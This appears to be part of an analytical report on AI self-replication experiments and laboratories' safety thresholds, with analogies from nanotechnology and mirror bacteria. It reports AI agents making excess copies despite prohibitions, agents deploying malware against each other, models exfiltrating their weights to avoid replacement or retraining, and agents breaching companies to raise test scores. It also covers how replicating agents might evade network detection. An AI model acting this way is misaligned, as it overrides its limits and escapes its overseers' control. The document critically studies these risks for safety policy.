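As in Palisade's test, the system doing the work did not copy itself. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Tom's Hardware correctly concluded that Anthropic had not shown that a small model can replicate itself across consumer devices without help. Zhou and Freeman write that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer make mistakes when they have to combine the steps.

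Their warning rests on a projection that small models, if they keep improving at their historical rate, will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and that small self-replicating models may be possible soon after. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a measure of general ability. A small model could reach GLM-5.2's score on that index and still be worse at long, error-prone installation work. Even if it did that work equally well, it would have matched GLM-5.2 only at a simplified task. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Canal said he would have started to worry in the summer of 2027, but he thought Anthropic's staff might know things that he didn't. Dario Amodei has made a much stronger claim, which the experiments don't come close to establishing. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become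 impossible to shut down* (2026) reports his suggestion that within a year AI could hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked devices.

The researchers also had each generation of a model leave notes for the next on what had worked and what had failed. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the notes. This is relevant to the argument about evolvable AI, since later copies inherited acquired skill, though only because the researchers had arranged it.

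### Whether AI systems copy themselves unasked

Palisade and the Fudan group told their systems to replicate. There is less evidence on whether a system would do so without being told to, and that evidence is harder to interpret.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on realistic work. In one task, an agent ran an online service in a simulated data centre and had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as the number of requests rose and fell. Nobody told it to copy itself, but it had a tool for adding copies of its service, and solving the problem required adding a few. The researchers therefore measured how often an agent made more copies than the task required, in ten trials per model.

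Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both solved the problem in every trial, so a test that recorded only success would have rated them equal. But Qwen made too many copies every time, 66 in all, while Claude made only 20 and never too many. GPT-4o made too many in just one trial in ten, yet made 38 copies in total. If two new copies were enough to solve the problem, as Claude's total suggests, that one trial must have produced at least 20. A model that rarely makes too many copies can therefore still make a large number in a single trial.

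Zhang and colleagues write that more than half of the models showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". That description is too strong for this task, because the agents used a copying tool that the researchers had provided, and the copies stayed where they were meant to run. Making more copies than necessary wastes resources, but it isn't an attempt to escape control. The researchers also report that models copied themselves less recklessly when they reasoned step by step first, but in both of the Qwen3 pairs that they compared, the difference was two trials out of ten.

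The results were more troubling when the researchers gave agents conflicting instructions, to keep the service fast but not use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in 20% of trials instead of 90%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successor, Claude Sonnet 4, had looked like one of the most careful models but still made copies in all ten trials, and Qwen3-32b did so in nine. An agent could hardly have followed both instructions, so some disobedience was almost unavoidable. Even so, the results show that a written prohibition doesn't reliably prevent copying.

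In August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model the job of moving a shared program into another programming language, but assigned them competing goals. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against each other, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Spreading malware is different from a model spreading its own weights, but the result suggests that an agent may use replication to achieve an ordinary goal, without any drive to survive or multiply.

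Earlier experiments found attempts at self-copying under more contrived conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites work from 2024 in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that their operators would replace them. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Both results depended on researchers first giving the model a reason to make the attempt. AISI gave models no such reason in its tests and, according to Transformer, found no evidence that they attempted to replicate spontaneously.

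The evidence on models' tendency to copy themselves therefore gives little reason to expect that a model in ordinary use will suddenly start copying itself to strangers' computers. Trouble seems more likely when a model's instructions conflict or when extra copies would help it finish a job.

### From test machines to the open internet

Critics have focused on how easy the test conditions were. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". Palisade's researchers concede much of this. Each target had a single planted weakness and none of the usual defences, such as software to detect intruders. Some login details were in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The agent also knew the target's address, whereas on the internet it would first have to find a machine that was vulnerable,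 reachable and equipped with a large enough graphics processor. The researchers think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside a test.

The researchers say that other work is measuring how well AI systems hack, and that their own contribution was to show what an agent can do once it is inside a computer. The July 2026 breach at OpenAI supports treating the two separately, because the agents involved broke into well-known companies whose computers nobody had set up as test targets. In other tests, AI systems have installed copies of themselves on easy targets. Nobody has tested whether one system can both break into a real target and copy itself there in the same run. Success at each step makes that more likely but doesn't establish it.

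Anthropic's test was easier still at this stage because the researchers removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. They left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models can exploit weaknesses. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that the break-in was trivial and that the network was only an emulation. He accepts that AI could automate adapting malware to new devices, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it "in a compelling way".

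The size of a model's files is another obstacle. Experts said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thought self-replication was currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. Palisade's researchers, whose agents moved about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model, reply that large transfers are routine in data centres that do AI work, so one more may not stand out. Their agents also used various transfer methods and settings, which makes it harder to write a rule that catches them all.

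The objection is stronger in a home, where few TV boxes have an ordinary reason to exchange a model's weights. Anthropic's researchers accept that transfers of several gigabytes would be noticeable. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports their view that a worm would have to spread more slowly to stay hidden, and that this favours defenders.

A system might avoid the large transfer. An infected machine could download an open-weight model from a public site, as some agents in Palisade's test did unprompted. An agent could also steal a customer's credentials for a commercial model and run on the provider's servers at the customer's expense. *Personality self-replicators* points out that some agents consist of small text files, around 50 kilobytes, with instructions for whatever model they use. The files Palisade's agents moved were more than two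 million times larger. But an agent this small depends on the company that runs the model, and defenders can stop it by having the company close the account, which they could not do to an agent running on copied weights.

Slow hardware is the clearest limit on an AI botnet of household devices. Anthropic's researchers estimate that, at the speed of the TV boxes, a small model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. Ordinary worms can spread to tens of thousands of machines in minutes. An attacker would also gain little computing power. Kimwolf, a conventional botnet, infected more than two million devices at its peak, and an AI botnet of that size would have roughly the computing power of 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

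If each new copy of an AI agent helped to spread it, going from one device to two million would take 21 doublings. At 28 hours per doubling, the whole process would last about 25 days, and at 150 hours it would last just over four months. These are minimum times, because they assume that nobody removes any copies, that vulnerable devices never run short and that every device can host a copy, whereas the larger model needed 15 boxes. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of work by an agent, but this makes the threat look more remote than it is, because the copies would share that work.

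Clearing infected devices quickly could stop an AI worm from spreading. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* recounts Anthropic's comparison with Mirai, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. Quarantining infected homes cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, against 74% where nobody notified the customers. If infections disappear at a steady rate, clearing 92% in 14 days means each lasts about five and a half days on average, and a worm would have to double in less than 3.8 days to keep growing. At the 74% rate, it would have up to 7.2 days to double. Anthropic estimates that setting up a new device would take 1.2 to 6.3 days, a range that includes the 3.8-day limit. A slow worm might therefore die out under a clean-up that internet providers have managed before, while a moderately faster one would keep spreading. Anthropic's researchers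 expect such worms to be able to adapt to defensive measures, which would make the clean-up less effective than it was against Mirai.

Bailey also disputes the word "self-replicating". In Anthropic's design, one model may be split across several devices, so no single device holds a complete copy. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, the number of infected devices would be a poor guide to the number of running models. At 15 devices per model, Kimwolf's two million devices would support about 133,000 models. He thinks AI will mainly change how much it costs to attack and to defend, and that the remedies are still patching, isolation and good passwords.

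Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher. He said that getting a small model to run on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, and he detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in appearing both powerful and responsible, and it filed to sell shares to the public soon after the study appeared. Canal thinks the companies are more likely worried about one another's recklessness. The motive matters less because the study's limits are stated openly enough that Tom's Hardware and Bailey could base their criticism on them. Martin's description of the experiment is fair, but it omits how fast success rates have risen from one generation of models to the next. Palisade's researchers base their case on that rise, and a weak result today does little to rebut it.

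### Copies outside tests

The people looking hardest for self-replicating AI had reported no case outside tests by the end of October 2026. NDTV quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing that month, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". On 31 October, Engadget published Bailey's view that self-replicating models were real but still "in the future". The agents in the July breach entered other companies' computers, but accounts of the breach describe them seeking a better test score, not leaving copies of themselves running.

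This is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary worm, which security companies around the world routinely look for. A few copies on rented servers, with the bills paid, would look much like any other customer's AI work. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said of the likelihood of AI models spreading autonomously that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

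## Which test results should trigger precautions

Nobody knows how soon an AI system might copy itself outside a test, so several laboratories have tied their precautions to test results instead of dates. A *capability threshold* is a test result at which a laboratory has said it will add safeguards or stop. Laboratories publish their thresholds and the corresponding safeguards in documents called *safety frameworks*. Anthropic's first framework had a threshold for replication. Anthropic has since dropped it and added one for self-improvement, and other laboratories have made similar choices.

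### How a threshold works

To set a threshold, a laboratory names a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, decides which score will trigger a safeguard (with a margin for error) and specifies that safeguard. Anthropic (2023) did all of this for autonomous replication in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's test for an early form of autonomous replication was a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic listed five as placeholders. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic would then need protections it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. For a model in storage, these mainly meant enough security that attackers without government backing would be unlikely to steal the weights. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause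 training.

As with *RepliBench*, this generous scoring made the threshold easy to reach. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each try would have about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five tasks. Anthropic chose this scoring because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded occasionally.

Anthropic measured its safety margin in *effective compute*, which is roughly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability if training methods had never improved. It wanted the test to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute of a model that would seriously worry it, and it would test again each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model that narrowly missed the threshold in one test would then have at most two-thirds of the worrying amount by the next test.

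That works only if the margin is in fact sixfold, and nobody knew how to check this. In an October 2024 entry in its online log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with the techniques it had. It had also finished a round of tests three days late and omitted some basic methods of getting the best performance from a model. The delay hardly matters, but the omitted methods could, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's best performance makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that risk to be low.

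### How replication lost its threshold

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions autonomous replication only as an example of an ability that might deserve similar attention.

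Anthropic explained in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, did not require ASL-3.

This explanation is plausible because Anthropic had written something similar in 2023. It thought a model at the threshold would probably not survive in the real world or get past even simple security around its own weights. It was more worried that someone would steal the model and misuse or improve it. But the 2023 policy also outlined a higher level, for a model that could clearly replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. Anthropic's changelog records no such threshold in any later version. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned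 AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for replication. Anthropic had a good argument for setting the threshold higher, but not for removing it.

Critics also disagreed about where the original threshold had been. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, examines whether passing half of the five tasks was the threshold itself or a "yellow line", an early warning set below it. The critic concluded that Anthropic hadn't clearly changed its policy on this point, but might have used a bad warning test. Reaching that conclusion required comparing several documents, which is a problem because outsiders can't hold a laboratory to a threshold they can't identify.

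The loss of the threshold has had less effect than one might expect, because Anthropic now applies ASL-3 protections to address a different risk, that its models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. However, these protections may not suit the risk of replication. An AI agent that works on the company's own systems and copies out its own weights is more like an insider than an outside thief, and in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop.

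Google DeepMind also dropped a replication threshold. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had one for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version left it out and added a section on models that might deceive the people overseeing them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, tracks self-improvement, hacking, and biological and chemical risks, and sets thresholds for them called "High" and "Critical". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Replication is in the "research categories", which cover risks that people understand less well and have no such thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system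 for evaluating AI risks* (2025) also lists in these categories a model's ability to hide what it can do, evade safeguards and prevent shutdown.

That was easier to defend in early 2025 than it is now. AISI and Palisade have since published tests of replication, so replication no longer seems impossible to measure. OpenAI could argue that copying does little harm by itself and that its hacking thresholds already cover the most dangerous part, but a hacking test can end at the break-in, and Palisade found that newer models had improved mainly at the steps after it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control, where replication would fit naturally.

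The Shanghai AI Laboratory still tests models for self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line as usual, but should keep monitoring it. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is above the red line, developers should suspend its development, deployment or both. In July 2025, the laboratory placed most of the 18 models it tested below the yellow line for replication and some reasoning models above it. The February 2026 version of the paper adds a scenario in which an agent faces repeated threats of termination.

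These results depend heavily on where the lines are. The Shanghai laboratory's 18 models included the two that the Fudan group said had crossed a red line, but the laboratory found that none crossed its own. It also had less at stake than Anthropic or OpenAI, because other developers had made all 18 models. A yellow result had no consequences for it, and it could not restrict how those developers used their models.

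### Thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same revision that removed the replication threshold. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or by dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. Anthropic was concerned that AI abilities might then advance faster than it could evaluate them. In March 2025, it split the two conditions into separate thresholds.

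By February 2026, Anthropic was finding the lower threshold hard to apply. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This mattered because the 2024 policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this scheme, including the earlier promise to pause.

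Anthropic's threshold for automated research, as reworded in July 2026, can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in substantial part to automation. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

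The first route concerns the whole research staff, so it is much harder to reach than the 2024 condition, which concerned one entry-level researcher. The second route excludes a case that Anthropic explicitly considered, in which progress would have slowed but AI kept it steady. The threshold would not apply there because nothing would suggest that progress was about to accelerate. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but if AI did most of the building, people could lose track of how their systems are built even at a steady pace. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, might be sensible.

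OpenAI's Critical threshold would be triggered even later. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that one of its indicators requires progress at five times the earlier pace, sustained for several months. The critic calculates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first, which would take a little over seven months at that pace. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace, which would bring about 14 months' worth of progress in the same seven months. It also applies when the company *expects* a doubling.

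The same critic objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement" or say how many months "several" is. The critic proposes instead halting when a model's *time horizon* passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. This rule would be clearer, but METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Two months of full-time work is about twenty times that, so someone would have to build a test with much longer tasks before the rule could work.

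The table compares the frameworks.

| Framework | Replication | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Threshold at half of a set of 2–8-hour tasks | Only a sketch for a higher level |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Possible future concern | One entry-level researcher automated, or dramatic acceleration |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Whole research staff replaceable, or progress doubled |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None, after having one in 2024 | AI research automated, or progress substantially accelerated |
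| OpenAI, 2025 | Research category without a threshold | High and Critical; one Critical indicator is fivefold acceleration |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025–2026 | Yellow and red lines | "Uncontrolled AI R&D", which has a different meaning |

The last entry is the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 finding that no model had crossed its yellow line for uncontrolled AI research and development. The experiment looked for models that appear to share their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others, so the result is no evidence about how much research AI systems can do.

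### How much AI research is already automated

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of this. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The share of work that Claude leads can't be converted directly into a rate of progress. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Even on that generous assumption, Claude would have to lead half of the work for the pace to double. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller, since experiments still have to wait for computing power. The index is therefore compatible with Anthropic being well short of its threshold.

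The speed of the change is more worrying. The rise from under 1% to 26% took six months. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed up to six months between full assessments, and its current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. A laboratory that assessed its models in February and again in August would have had no warning of the rise between the two assessments.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached a goal it calls an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That month, OpenAI also wrote that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today",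 according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The two statements are compatible because an intern works on problems that people have chosen.

Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for its index. A company has mixed incentives, because a high degree of automation impresses investors but crossing a threshold brings extra duties, so it benefits from measuring the two differently. OpenAI used outside evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement when it released GPT-5.5, according to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. Anthropic must have its risk report reviewed externally if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and if it removes important information from the public version. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps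 to oversee the company, can also request a review. Otherwise, Anthropic's own judgement of the threshold determines whether outsiders must check its work.

### Too early or too late

A threshold has to give a laboratory enough time to prepare. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the threshold has a margin of m, the time between reaching the threshold and reaching the dangerous level is

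years of warning = ln(m) / ln(g)

Anthropic's sixfold margin would last about ten months at its illustrative growth rate of ninefold a year. But a laboratory that tests only after each fourfold increase may learn more than seven months late that it has entered the margin, which leaves about two months.

Some safeguards take much longer than that. In 2023, Anthropic expected the security for its next level, ASL-4, to take "multiple years of advance planning". Two years' warning at ninefold annual growth would require an 81-fold margin. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the same margin would give only one year's warning. Self-improvement would therefore shorten the warning from every other threshold, including any for replication.

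If the margin is very large, however, the threshold would apply to models that are plainly not dangerous yet. Staff would see costly safeguards that protected against no present danger, competitors would operate without them, and the company would be tempted to relax the rule. Anthropic's replication threshold was probably a mild case of this. Its original level was low, and Anthropic abandoned it within 13 months.

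Competition can weaken a threshold's effect even if the threshold itself stays the same. In 2023, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own added, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Since version 3.0 of its policy, it has been able to cite competitors' risks as part of its case for going ahead, though it needs approval from its board and the Trust if that argument plays a major role. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed for the release of a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Safety experts were divided over the change.

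One OpenAI model, Astra, has reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that in 2025 the company had specified safeguards for the High level but not for Critical. Its policy at Critical was to pause development until it had better controls, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, several experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models seemed to have reached Critical already. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a different model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it.

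The threshold did change OpenAI's behavior. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run and stopped much of its other work on Astra until it could meet a stricter security standard, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. The added monitoring used about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI was still designing safeguards that it should have had ready. It also announced, just as its models were reaching the thresholds, that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the breach and Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards, so the rewrite may make the rules stricter, but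 a company that can rewrite its thresholds when it reaches them could also loosen them.

Laboratories could apply light safeguards early and stricter ones later, as the Shanghai laboratory does with its two lines. For replication, a yellow line could be a model installing a working copy of itself on a poorly defended computer when asked. Some models have already done this, so the safeguards would apply now, but they could be as simple as counting copies and requiring a person to approve new ones. A red line could be a model breaking into a well-defended computer and keeping copies running there without help. At that point, the laboratory would need much stronger containment or would have to stop. If the yellow line turned out to be too cautious, the laboratory would have lost little and would have less reason to abandon it.

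Anthropic found that fixed tests of this kind go out of date quickly, and that they can miss new dangers or be too strict. Since 2024 it has preferred to build a broader case that a model is safe. A good case can include evidence that no single test covers, such as signs that a model is hiding its abilities. But Anthropic accepts that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good case. A fixed score at least lets outsiders see when a company has passed it, so it is better to keep a few simple tests as a minimum and require the broader case as well.

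OpenAI has since proposed that laboratories share thresholds, so that none falls behind the others by stopping at one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December, reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not settled where the first threshold would be or how a laboratory would pass the check.

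## Limiting how many copies are made

A laboratory can limit copying by building nothing that copies itself, having a person approve each new copy, capping the total number of copies, or giving each machine a counter that stops the copying after a fixed number of generations. Engineers worked out many of the details for physical machines long before any AI system copied itself in a test. Biologists have recently faced a similar choice about a new kind of organism.

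### Rules for machines nobody had built

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to build copies of themselves from natural materials could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario *grey goo*. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, co-sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, where Drexler and others drafted precautions for laboratories that might one day build such machines.

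The guidelines that followed, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, state that artificial replicators must not be capable of replication "in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Designers should limit proliferation, make replicating systems traceable, have them generate *audit trails* (records of their copying), and build in safety mechanisms, such as a date on which a machine stops working. The guidelines are meant to make copying impossible without the operator's cooperation, but they set no maximum number of copies.

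Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft the guidelines, favour two designs that limit copying. In a *broadcast architecture*, the machine stores no plan of itself and builds only what an outside transmitter tells it to, so copying stops when the operator stops transmitting. In a *vitamin architecture*, the machine depends on a substance that doesn't occur in nature. Freitas and Merkle thought these designs left almost no possibility of replication outside a highly artificial setting.

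Jacobstein (2006), who led the later revisions of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, was more guarded. He accepted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls. He also argued that industry does not need machines that can copy themselves unaided, because a factory could use specialised tools, each as harmless outside the factory as a light bulb out of its socket. If he is right, industry would lose very little by not building autonomous replicators.

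Freitas and Merkle also wanted a ban, but only on the most dangerous machines, chiefly those that forage for their own materials. They opposed banning the whole field because they expected such a ban to fail and to hold back mainly the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for giving up the research, replied that the kind of defence they had in mind looked too dangerous to deploy.

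Jacobstein pointed out that even a ban that is 99.99% effective leaves the technology to the 0.01% who ignore it. This matters more for replicators than for most dangerous goods. Suppose a ban cuts the number of machines released from 10,000 to one. If the machines double in number every day, that one will become 10,000 in about 13 days. The delay is useful only if someone is ready to act in that time.

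One nanotechnology company, Zyvex, endorsed the guidelines in 2000, but they had little effect on law. In 2003 they influenced a US House bill that called for a study of safety rules for self-replicating machines, but the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but said people could relax them later, as biologists had relaxed their rules on genetic engineering. Nobody has built the machines they cover, so it is unclear whether laboratories would follow them if doing so were expensive.

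### A counter that runs down

A laboratory that allows some copying needs a way to stop it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites work from 1980 on replicators that stop after making a finite number of copies. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), Ellery designed a mechanism for this. He is an engineer at Carleton University in Canada who is developing machines that would build copies of themselves from lunar rock.

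Ellery took the idea from human cells. Their chromosomes end in *telomeres*, repetitive stretches of DNA that shorten each time the cell divides. After about 50 divisions, the telomeres are too short for the cell to keep dividing. Biologists call this the Hayflick limit.

Ellery's machine would store its plan in magnetic core memory, an old technology that tolerates radiation well, with a tail of blank memory cells attached. Before each round of copying, the machine would physically remove one cell from its tail, then give the new machine a tail of the same shortened length. Copying would end when no tail remained. The parent's tail has to shorten too, because otherwise the parent could keep making copies forever. Ellery thinks removing a physical part is more robust than subtracting one from a stored number.

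How many machines such a limit allows depends on what else the rule says. Suppose that each machine makes two copies and then stops, and that copying ends after 10 generations. Counting the first machine, the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^10 = 2^11 − 1 = 2,047

Ellery assumes instead that every machine makes two copies in every generation until the counter runs out, so the population triples each time. After 10 generations there would be 3^10, or 59,049, about 29 times as many. His example is a limit of 13 generations, which allows about 1.6 million machines by his formula (he gives 1.5 million). For exploring the galaxy he proposes 24 generations and gives a population of 424 billion, but the formula gives 282 billion. The larger figure matches the sum of the populations at every generation, which would count surviving machines repeatedly. A rule that limits only generations is therefore incomplete,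 because the number of copies each machine may make affects the population just as strongly.

A counter can also fail. If it fails in one copy per million, the 2,047 machines of the first example would include about 0.002 faulty copies on average, or one faulty copy in about 500 such projects. Doubling the limit to 20 generations would produce 2,097,151 machines and about 2 faulty copies, roughly a thousand times as many, with about an 88% chance of at least one. A single faulty copy can defeat the limit if it passes on its fault, because nothing then limits the number of its descendants.

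Ellery's counter would be reliable if each machine made one copy at a time, but he identifies a likely point of failure when a machine makes two. Giving both copies tails of equal length requires a second counter, such as a toggle switch, and if the switch sticks, the machine keeps copying without shortening its tail. He compares this to cancer. In 85–90% of human tumours, the cells produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and so escape the limit on division.

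The second counter only makes the population grow faster. With one copy at a time, reaching 1.5 million machines takes 20 or 21 generations instead of 13. A designer who put safety first could leave the second counter out.

Ellery keeps the counter and adds a backup. If a machine starts a third copy in one generation, a stored computer virus overwrites the *neural networks* that control it, so that they can only output their own settings. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million. Ellery's safeguards might not fail independently, because he would store the virus in the same kind of memory as the machine's plan, and one memory fault could disable both the counter and the virus.

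The counter is still only a design. When Ellery published it, his group had 3D-printed an electric motor but no working computing device. He said in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* that he wasn't convinced grey goo was realistic, because replicators can spread only as far as their resources allow. Part of his aim was to reassure people that engineers were thinking about the consequences.

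### The decision not to build mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had spent years working towards mirror organisms, warned in the journal *Science* against making one. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria would probably have little effect on them. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants.

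Two of the scientists explained in Think Global Health that designers could make mirror bacteria depend on nutrients found only in a laboratory, just as machines with a vitamin architecture depend on parts they cannot make themselves. The scientists rejected this approach because, once anyone could build a mirror bacterium, a person with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the dependence. It would protect against accidents but do little to stop someone who wants the organism to spread.

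After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The statement puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create it, as the Beijing statement does with AI developers. By 2025 the two writers knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal.

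Restraint was unusually easy in this case because mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, few people were working on them, and no company depended on them. Researchers who want mirror molecules for medicines can make them without creating a mirror organism, and the scientists urging restraint want that work to continue. A laboratory asked to give up something it already sells would find the decision much harder.

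Others have since tried to turn the warning into lasting rules. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*, John Glass, who helped make the first cell with a synthetic genome, called for laws against building mirror life, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund attempts to create it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. In July 2026, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* proposed to stop its creation "by anyone, anywhere". RAND's researchers want the United States to start work on laws and treaties now because they take so long, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.

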